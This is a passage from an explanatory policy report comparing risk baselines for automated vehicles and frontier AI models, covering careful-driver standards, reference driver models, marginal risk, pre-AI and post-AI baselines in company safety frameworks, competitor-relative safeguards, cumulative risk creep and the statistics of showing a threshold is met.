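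The government also decided against a standard above careful and competent. Nobody had defined one, and respondents mostly suggested the same behaviours for it as for the ordinary standard. It would also have gone beyond the UN rules, and the government expected this to delay self-driving vehicles and their benefits. One respondent warned that very cautious vehicles might provoke aggressive driving from the people around them. Others thought the chosen standard was too low for machines. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

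The approach rests on the prediction that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and roads will become safer. This is plausible, since such drivers are safer than average. But the list of behaviours comes from human driving, and the government expects automated vehicles to bring some different risks, so a vehicle could do everything on the list and still fail in a way that no human would.

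Monitoring is meant to catch this. The transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how the fleet has performed and whether it is meeting the Act's two aims. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers in this monitoring should be with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances. Those drivers' crash rate would be hard to calculate even today without a record of their mileage.

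The second aim will also change over time without any amendment. The government wants to cut road deaths and serious injuries by 65% from 2022–2024 levels by 2035. If safer roads and safer ordinary cars achieved much of that, a self-driving fleet that improved road safety in 2027 might be making it worse by 2035. The draft principles set no date or trigger for reconsidering what "careful and competent" means in the first aim.

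### Turning a careful driver into a test

One way to make the standard testable is to use a reference driver model, a set of equations for what a good driver would do in an emergency. An engineer describes a dangerous situation, calculates the outcome for the modelled driver, and requires the automated system to do at least as well.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in front of a car in the example city. The distance the car needs to stop is

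stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres per second, a driver who reacts in 1.0 second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

13.4 × 1.0 + 13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) = 13.4 + 12.8 = 26.2 metres

A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian who was 30 metres away fails, because the reference driver would have stopped in time. If the pedestrian was 25 metres away, the reference driver would have hit them at about 9 miles an hour, so the robotaxi fails only if it hits them at a higher speed. The result depends heavily on which reference driver the engineer assumes.

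| Speed before braking | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching a pedestrian 25 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 0.5 seconds | 20 metres | Stops in time |
| 30 mph | 1.0 second | 26 metres | 9 mph |
| 30 mph | 1.5 seconds | 33 metres | 24 mph |
| 20 mph | 1.0 second | 15 metres | Stops in time |

*All rows assume braking at 7 metres per second squared.*

An extra half-second of reaction time raises the permitted impact speed from 9 to 24 miles an hour, which could decide whether the pedestrian survives. The last row matters as much, because a careful driver might already have slowed to 20 beside a row of parked cars. If the calculation starts only when the pedestrian appears, it leaves out that precaution, and a robotaxi with quick reactions could pass the test while driving too fast for the street.

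An older rule, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), already works this way. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without input from the driver. One of its hazards is the cut-in, when a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. Guidance annexed to the regulation models an attentive human in four steps:

- The driver notices the other car once it has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
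- The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
- Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins.
- The brakes reach full force, about 7.6 metres per second squared, after 0.6 seconds more.

Engineers run this model through many combinations of speed and distance. If the modelled driver avoids a crash, they class it as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it too.

The regulation also contains a formula that assessors can apply directly. The system must avoid the collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking,

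time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The formula for the limit is the stopping-distance equation divided by speed, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the limit is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, so the system has to avoid the crash if the other car is more than about 12 metres ahead and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The 0.72 seconds and the 0.35-second reaction time add up to 1.07 seconds, close to the 1.15 seconds that the modelled human takes between noticing and braking.

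This test doesn't use crash rates, so it would work just as well in a city with no human drivers. But it covers only one hazard on one kind of road. City streets would need models for cyclists, junctions, double-parked vans and much else.

Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes a more demanding reference driver, a modelled human who is sober and awake and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo acknowledges that no such driver exists. The model's reaction time depends on surprise instead of being fixed. Timing starts when events depart from what the driver expected, and the response is quicker when the change is sudden, as when the car ahead brakes hard. Waymo based this timing on recordings of ordinary driving because people in laboratory studies are told what signal to wait for, which makes their reaction times misleading.

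Waymo then reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from between 2008 and 2017, and put both its software and the modelled driver in the position of the vehicle that had to respond. Where an emergency developed, the modelled driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes and the software 75%. The modelled driver reduced serious injury risk by 84% and the software by 93%. The software also prevented more than half of the avoidable crashes without an urgent manoeuvre, often by slowing down early.

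These results are encouraging but limited. The company tested its own software in simulation, and 62.5% and 75% are five-eighths and six-eighths, which suggests the sample contained few crashes. The test also included only situations in which human drivers had crashed, so it couldn't reveal those that people handle easily and software doesn't.

Behaviour-based tests cover more of ordinary driving. British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. In considering how to assess automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Examiners can judge foresight and courtesy, which are hard to put into equations. However, a driving test works because a person who handles ten junctions well will almost certainly handle the eleventh.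 Software can fail at the eleventh because of an odd shadow, so it has to be tested in far more situations than a learner.

After launch, regulators can watch for risky driving instead of waiting for crashes. A European Commission presentation from October 2026 reports tests of possible indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The high score is unsurprising, because a car about to hit another is bound to be close to it. An indicator is more useful if it signals risk well before anything goes wrong.

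Even a perfect description of good conduct does not settle how often a vehicle may depart from it. Suppose the example city's robotaxis drive 50 million miles a year and meet two red lights a mile. If they run one red light in ten million, they will run ten a year. A human driver could be prosecuted for running even one. A regulator who allows none may have to reject every fleet. Allowing ten would mean setting a rate again, but for bad driving instead of harm.

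### Why a good average may not be enough

Koopman and Widen (2024) best set out the case for judging conduct as well as crash rates, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They accept that automated vehicles should do less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this can't be the only test, because an average can improve while individuals suffer harm that nobody would excuse if a human driver had caused it.

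Koopman and Widen's clearest example is negligence. Suppose pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a robotaxi rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who killed somebody that way could not use an otherwise excellent record as a defense. They write that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold the software to the same standard as a human driver, make its manufacturer responsible, and want negligent driving to be extremely rare.

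Koopman and Widen also imagine a case in which road deaths fall by half, but everyone still killed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They would allow no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups. A conduct rule about school buses could prevent this harm at once, whereas a comparison of child death rates might take years to reveal the problem.

Good equipment can also conceal bad driving. Suppose an automated car has 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because it has automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. The automated driver might still be more dangerous than a human driving the same car, and a comparison with the average car wouldn't show this. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. A regulator can detect it by comparing the same car's safety with the automated driver on and off.

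Koopman and Widen also want manufacturers to follow the industry's own safety standards. These include ISO 26262 on failures in a vehicle's electronics, ISO 21448 on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and UL 4600 on evaluating autonomous products. The standards require a company to look for hazards and deal with them, without prescribing a technology. Koopman and Widen consider this necessary because measuring a death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, too many to complete before deciding whether to launch. Companies in many other industries where failures kill use compliance with such standards to justify confidence before launch. Compliance is evidence of careful engineering, but a carefully engineered vehicle can still drive badly.

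Judging conduct alone can also miss harm, as Koopman and Widen describe. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver, with the other driver at fault every time. The robotaxi would look blameless even though its passengers suffered more injuries. Koopman and Widen therefore want a fleet to do better than human drivers both on crashes it causes and on all crashes, regardless of fault.

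### Whether conduct rules could cost lives

Supporters of early deployment reply that a strict conduct rule could keep a life-saving system off the road. Suppose the example city's fleet drives 50 million miles a year and causes 1.0 injury crash per million miles, compared with 4.0 for human drivers. The fleet would cause 50 injury crashes a year, five of them by rolling through stop signs. If the city banned it for a year to prevent those five, and people drove the same miles instead, they would cause 200 injury crashes, 150 more than the fleet.

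Koopman and Widen predict that at least some people concerned with public safety will object to a pattern of harm that a company could reduce at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen. Regulators can address such a pattern without a ban. American regulators already treat some bad driving by software as a defect, and Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in 2022 because their software let them roll through stop signs. A recall can be a software update, so the cars don't have to be taken off the road for a year. A conduct rule that requires automatic suspension may lose much of the cars' safety benefit, but a rule that requires a prompt repair and restricts the cars' use of the affected streets until then keeps most of it.

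The reply also depends on the city already knowing that its fleet is four times as safe, which nobody knows when a new system launches. Koopman and Widen note that in 2023 robotaxi companies were each claiming perhaps one to three million miles, while Americans drove about 74 million miles for every road death. At that point, most of the evidence a regulator had was about conduct and engineering. Withdrawing a fleet over a rare lapse is much harder to justify after hundreds of millions of miles with far fewer injuries.

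Some rules may also be bad, since strictly obeying a speed limit or lane marking can occasionally be less safe than doing what sensible drivers do. Koopman and Widen want companies to ask legislators to change such laws rather than decide for themselves which to ignore. This is slower, but it leaves the decision with people voters can remove from office.

### Whether the standard escapes baseline drift

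A conduct standard doesn't drift when the mix of people still driving changes. If the example city's cautious drivers switch to robotaxis first, the measured human crash rate rises, but the formula for a cut-in stays the same.

The standard also works fairly well when individuals lose skill. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one. By the same reasoning, somebody who drives badly in 2040 because their car usually drives itself would get no allowance for being out of practice.

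The standard can change, however, because negligence depends on what was reasonable in the circumstances, including what other people do and know. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients who were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Doctors knew of the danger by the time of the trial, but the court judged the anaesthetist by the knowledge of 1947 and found no negligence. The same conduct would have been negligent a few years later, although no legislature had changed the rule.

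Courts usually look to common practice for guidance, but they are not bound by it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they might have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

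Courts give professional practice more weight in medical cases. Under the English test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a court can reject a practice that has no logical basis, but it rarely does. If the profession takes up AI, what counts as competent care will change. For some years it may be acceptable to read scans either with or without AI, because a responsible body of doctors could still be reading them unaided. Eventually a radiologist who refused to use AI might be unable to cite such a body in their defence.

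Suppose a hospital requires that an AI system reading scans alone miss no more cancers than a competent radiologist. Suppose also that competent radiologists miss 20 in every 100 cancers when they work unaided and 12 when they use AI. A system that misses 15 would pass while radiologists normally work unaided but fail once they normally use AI, although neither the system nor the wording of the rule has changed. The standard could also become looser. If it became accepted practice to glance quickly at the software's conclusion, a competent radiologist might miss more cancers than before.

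Driving has the same problem. A careful driver already uses headlights and seat belts, and may soon be expected to use automatic emergency braking. If robotaxis become much safer than people, a human driver's most careful choice may be to let the car drive. Comparing a system with "a careful and competent human driver" would then mean comparing it with a robotaxi.

What counts as an "unreasonable risk" also changes as technology improves. According to Koopman and Widen, the factors American regulators consider when they apply the phrase include the state of the art, the availability of other designs and the feasibility of removing the risk. A blind spot that no manufacturer could fix in 2026 might be a reasonable risk then but an unreasonable one in 2030 if a competitor is selling a better sensor.

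Reference driver models don't shift in this way because their numbers stay fixed until somebody changes them. A city that adopts one is in effect adopting a frozen baseline of human skill rather than human crashes. The model can still go out of date. Waymo's depends on what surprises a driver, and people learn what to expect from the traffic around them. On streets full of robotaxis they would expect different things, and there might be too few human drivers left to measure those expectations.

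A regulator can control drift in the standard by publishing the reference driver's reaction time, braking and behaviour, the year they describe, and whether that driver has any help from AI. Any later change would then be a visible decision. If the regulator lets "careful and competent" follow current practice, it will increasingly judge new AI systems against people using earlier ones.

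## Comparing an AI system with the world before AI or with other AI systems

Companies that build general-purpose AI models already judge new systems partly against earlier ones. For the most serious dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they have no data on past harm comparable to a city's crash records. They usually ask how much more likely the harm becomes when people have the model than in a world where they don't, and the answer depends on which world they choose for the comparison.

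### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk in the baseline world

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains why companies prefer such comparisons to estimates of absolute risk, the total chance of harm. Catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little data, but a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare how many people in each succeed.

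Suppose somebody attempts a certain kind of attack once every 20 years on average, and 2% of attempts succeed. The yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the yearly chance becomes 1.5 in 1,000, so the marginal risk is 1 in 2,000 per year. An uplift study on a harmless substitute task might detect the improvement from 2% to 3% even if nobody knew how often people attempt attacks. But if people attempted one every year, the same improvement would make the marginal risk 1 in 100 per year.

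A company therefore still needs some estimate of absolute risk to know whether an increase matters. Koessler and colleagues want companies to state marginal risk in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. Analysts break an attack into steps and estimate each step for attackers without language models, using historical rates, past incidents and expert advice. They then repeat the estimates for attackers who have the models.

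The comparison is less useful for dangers that AI creates, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Without AI that risk is zero, so the marginal risk is the whole risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal risk mainly for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks.

### Dated baselines in company policies

Some companies set a date for the baseline world. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before release once a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI compares this assistance with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. It also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same harm at the same scale and cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021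 as an example date for those existing tools.

OpenAI uses 2024 as the reference year for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the lower threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. One way to reach the higher threshold is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. If the higher threshold were reached, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

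In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It repeats the 2021 wording for biological and chemical threats, but its levels for loss of control have no 2024 comparison. The middle level describes a model "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks. That wording doesn't specify whether the expert has AI help, so its meaning could drift in the same way as that of "a careful and competent driver". The lowest level for cyberattacks covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which also have no date and include more capable AI models every year.

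Anthropic, Google and Meta have all replaced their policies since early 2026.

| Company | Danger | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research | Its researchers and its rate of progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Helping skilled teams develop new biological or chemical weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
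| Anthropic | Speeding up AI research | The expected rate of progress, and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI |
| Google | Misuse of models | A world without generative AI |
| Google | Speeding up AI research | Historical rates of progress |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes in general | No date in the general definition |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the 2023 baseline in a footnote. This baseline includes early chatbots, so it is slightly less strict than OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also gives its baseline in a footnote, but that baseline excludes generative AI without specifying a year. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario.

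Anthropic has struggled to word its baseline for AI research. The February 2026 version of its policy referred to compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the rate at which AI itself improves. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate of progress means they improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, while doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less.

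In July, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross its threshold by only offsetting a slowdown in progress. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools bring it back up to that rate. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect AI progress that keeps accelerating, and here progress might continue at the old rate. That is a sensible choice for this purpose, but it means that Anthropic's researchers could come to depend on AI for half of their progress without crossing this part of the threshold.

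### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) names the two main choices of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used.

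Suppose 2% of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, 6% can with the best model already on the market, and 6.5% can with a new model.

| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline world | Success rate with the new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI | 2.0% | 6.5% | 4.5 points |
| Post-AI | 6.0% | 6.5% | 0.5 points |

Both results are correct. The post-AI result is the better estimate of what this release will change, because anyone who wants help can already get most of it elsewhere. The pre-AI result measures the total change caused by AI. A company that reported only the 0.5 points would leave out nearly all of the increase since people began using AI.

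Anyone using a post-AI baseline also has to decide whose models to include. Koessler and colleagues note that it could cover all existing systems or only those of competitors. If it includes the company's own last model, the risk from that model raises the baseline and makes the new model seem to add less risk. They also warn against including models that competitors are expected to release, since each company could then justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

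The same policy can use both baselines at different stages. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether it has reached a misuse threshold. When it then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the marginal risk of its own release "likely low". OpenAI likewise combines its 2021 baseline with a clause that lets it relax safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. A fixed date therefore protects against baseline drift only when a company decides whether a model has reached a threshold. A regulator who wants to know how much risk a company will accept has to check which baseline applies when the company chooses its safeguards.

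### Lowering safeguards because a competitor has

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of these references were new. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would consider loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. By October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their provisions in 2025.

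Three of the six are still clear cases. Anthropic and Google kept a comparison with competitors in their 2026 policies, and OpenAI says it will continue to use the framework that contains its clause. Meta is now a less clear case. Its 2025 threshold applied only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", so two equally dangerous models could each have fallen outside it because the other existed. The new wording, "substantially contribute", removes that loophole. Meta still compares each model with similar ones from other companies, mainly to anticipate risks and choose tests. Microsoft and Amazon were the least explicit of the six in 2025. Microsoft compared its models with available tools, including open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), and Amazon compared its models with "existing tools", which might include other models.

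The companies' main reason is that one developer's safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use another developer's model. OpenAI would relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a competitor had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Williams and colleagues suspect a commercial reason too, since safeguards take time and money.

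According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it couldn't. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

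The new policy partly guards against misuse of this argument. Anthropic must report the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk to proceed when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. When a decision relies heavily on the argument, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve it.

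Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the comparison reliably. A company would have to know what a competitor's model can do, and assessing its own model is already hard. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The company would also have to judge the competitor's safeguards, some of which are secret or invisible from outside. Errors would probably favour the company making the judgement, because it has a commercial interest in finding its competitor less safe.

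Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a company's model, and its safeguards stop all of them. If 70 switch to an unprotected competitor and the other 30 give up, removing the safeguards would raise the number of people misusing AI from 70 to 100. Some of the 30 might not know that the competitor's model can help, or might find it too hard to run. Without the safeguards, some of the 70 might also do more harm by combining two models with different strengths. The companies' argument holds fully only if everyone can switch easily and no one gains from using a second model.

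The case for comparing a system with other AI systems is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm depends on how many people use it, and a competitor's equally bad chatbot doesn't protect any of them. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which together nearly double the risk.

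A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept has become an accepted excuse for unacceptable risks. Part of the argument there is that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be no more than three to ten times lower than the total. A reply disputes this with the case of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is

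1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

and without one of the developers it would be

1 − 0.2² = 96.0%

Each developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The reply's arithmetic is right, but marginal risk is a bad excuse because it shrinks as the other developers become more dangerous. If each developer had a 1% chance instead, the total would be about 3%, and each developer's marginal risk would be about a third of it. Three developers could all truthfully report a small marginal risk while a catastrophe was almost certain.

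Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines. Exposure at any two would have caused the disease, so each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill without its contribution, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An AI company that introduced a safeguard and then removed it might be in a worse position, because it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

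Williams and colleagues object mostly to what could happen under these clauses, and their brief reports no case of a company using one to lower its safeguards. Their concern is still reasonable, because one careless developer could give all the others permission to lower their safeguards too. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

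### How small increases accumulate

Comparison with other AI systems can also raise risk gradually, without any company behaving recklessly. If each release may add 5% to the risk of the last, then after n releases

risk = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ

and 20 releases multiply the risk by about 2.65.

| Increase allowed per release | After 5 releases | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
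| 2% | 1.10 times | 1.22 times | 1.49 times | 2.21 times |
| 5% | 1.28 times | 1.63 times | 2.65 times | 7.04 times |
| 10% | 1.61 times | 2.59 times | 6.73 times | 45.3 times |

This is the same process as biocreep in drug trials, but AI companies release models far more often than drug companies replace medicines. If five companies each released four models a year and compared each one with the most dangerous model available, they would make 20 such comparisons a year.

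The permitted increase also grows with each release. If the yearly risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and every release raises it by the full 5% allowed, the first would add 5 in a million and the twentieth about 13 in a million. The total would pass 1 in 1,000 at the 48th release.

These figures assume that every release uses its whole allowance. A new model may be safer than the last, and better defences elsewhere, such as software that finds and fixes security holes, may lower the risk for everyone. Nobody has measured how fast the total is growing. But Ziosi and colleagues share the concern that a shifting baseline could hide rising risk across the industry, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with the previous release most firmly for open-weight models. Nobody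 can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any risk it adds to the baseline is likely to stay.

As with biocreep, the remedy is to also measure the total risk against a fixed point. A regulator might let each release add 5% but require the combined risk to stay below 1.5 times the pre-AI level. Eight such releases would bring the risk to 1.48 times that level, and a ninth would break the limit. In the example city, suppose a fleet starts at 1.0 injury crash per million miles and each replacement is the permitted 5% worse. The 24th replacement would be the first to exceed the city's original threshold of 3.2, but the rate would already have more than tripled.

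A limit on combined risk needs someone to track the risk across companies and decide who may use the remaining allowance. If the first eight releases used it up, a ninth company would be shut out even if its model was no more dangerous than the earlier ones. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. An explicit risk threshold would help define "unacceptable", but someone has to set it before the combined risk reaches that level.

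### Requiring new systems to match the safest

A regulator could instead require each new system to be at least as safe as the safest one already in use:

new system's risk ≤ lowest risk among existing systems

Under this rule the permitted risk can fall but never rise. If the example city has three robotaxi fleets with 0.7, 1.0 and 1.6 injury crashes per million miles, the next fleet's rate must be 0.7 or lower. If its rate is 0.5, that becomes the limit for the fleet after it. The rule doesn't require a human baseline, and a careless competitor can't raise the limit.

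Anthropic has adopted a conditional version for its most capable models. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own models until it can. If just one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises to try significantly to match it, but not necessarily to delay its models.

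An unconditional rule would block useful systems in several situations. One is when the safest system is safe because it does very little. A model that refuses every question about biology helps neither attackers nor doctors, and a medical model required to be as safe could never be deployed. A regulator can avoid this by comparing only systems that do the same job.

The rule can also block a system that is safer than what it would replace. Suppose the fleet with a rate of 0.7 serves only the city centre, and a new fleet with a rate of 0.9 wants to serve suburbs where people still drive, with a rate of 4.0. Over 10 million miles, the new fleet would have 9 injury crashes where human drivers would have 40. Rejecting it for failing to match 0.7 would lead to 31 more injury crashes. The case for the strict rule is much stronger where the new fleet would only take passengers from the safer one.

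Chance can also make the limit too strict. Suppose five fleets each have a true rate of 1.0 crashes per million miles and have each driven 20 million miles. Each can expect 20 crashes, but the luckiest of the five will typically have about 15, a measured rate of about 0.75. If the limit were set at that rate, a sixth fleet as safe as the others would probably fail. The regulator could allow a margin for uncertainty or use the average of the best few fleets, although a margin would again leave some room for risk to rise gradually. An established company might also welcome a rule that uses its own expensive safeguards to keep cheaper rivals out.

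A new AI system that is as safe as the safest existing one may still not be safe enough, because every existing system could pose an unacceptable risk.

### Whether anyone can still test a past baseline

A baseline fixed at a past date doesn't change, but it becomes harder to measure over time. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a novice using its model with one using the tools available in 2021. Researchers can't easily recreate 2021 conditions because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, many web pages contain AI-generated text, and most volunteers have probably learned something from a chatbot.

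Most uplift studies use people with internet access as the comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a large randomised trial in which 153 novices did practical work in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the control group could use the internet but not language models. The online studies of hidden AI use found that telling participants not to use AI isn't enough to keep it out of a control group. Researchers also have to block chatbots and the AI answers in search results, and make sure that nobody gets AI help on a phone or at home. Some of this is easier in a supervised laboratory.

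About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the control group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that those models did not enable most novices to do the work, but only weak evidence that they made no difference, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The trial also can't show what newer models would do, or how much AI would help people with more training or time.

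The trial also did not test the 2021 baseline directly. Its control group used a recent version of the internet, and any AI-written material they found there would have made the two groups more alike. If the internet has become more helpful since 2021, comparing AI users with this control group understates how much better the AI users would do than novices in 2021. The understatement may be small for now, but it will grow as AI becomes part of ordinary tools. Recruiting people to work without AI may also get harder, as METR found with developers who refused to do so.

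Old AI models are easier to preserve than old working conditions. A company can store a model from 2023 and run it again years later, so Anthropic's 2023 baseline is partly reproducible. Researchers could give one group the stored model and another the new one, and then combine the result with an older study that had an unaided group. Suppose that the older study found that the stored model made success 1.4 times as likely as the internet alone, and a new study finds the latest model 1.5 times better again. Together they imply

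1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1

If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.3, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.5. The calculation also relies on the constancy assumption that the old model's advantage over the internet has not changed.

Baselines for AI research have a different weakness. OpenAI can tell from its own dates how long a new generation of models took in 2024, without recruiting anyone, but it has to judge which later improvement is "equivalent" to the one in 2024. Its other 2024 baseline, the productivity of its researchers, is harder to recover because they now work with AI. Google plans to assess its thresholds for AI research using information about its own progress as well as tests. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult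 and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

A regulator who wants to keep a pre-AI baseline should pay now for control groups that work without AI, and archive their tasks, instructions, permitted websites and results. Later researchers could repeat the tasks with new models and compare their results with the archived ones. Publishing the details of a dangerous task could help an attacker, so the archive would need restricted access, and outside reviewers would need permission to check it.

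## Showing that a system meets its threshold

The amount of evidence a company needs to show that its system meets a regulator's threshold depends on the anchor. Suppose a robotaxi fleet in the example city has a true rate of 2.0 injury crashes per million miles. If the limit is fixed at 3.2, the fleet needs about 15 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that it passes. If the limit is instead 0.8 times the current human rate, the city has to measure that rate too. When the human rate is 4.0, the limit is still 3.2, but the same chance of passing requires about 27 million miles from robotaxis and another 27 million from human drivers. The non-inferiority trial of Fleets A and B needed about 49 million miles from each.

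A fixed number requires the least testing because only the system's rate is uncertain. A frozen baseline requires the same amount, but only because the city treats the old human rate as exact. A standard of conduct requires tests in many situations, so mileage alone is a poor measure of the evidence that a system meets it.

### The rule of three

The simplest calculation is for a system that has not yet caused the harm at all. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no events in n units of exposure is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so

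95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A fleet with no injury crashes in its first million miles could still have a rate of up to 3 per million. For a medical study of n patients, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 20 patients, the exact limit is 13.9%, while the rule of three gives 15%. The difference shrinks as n grows.

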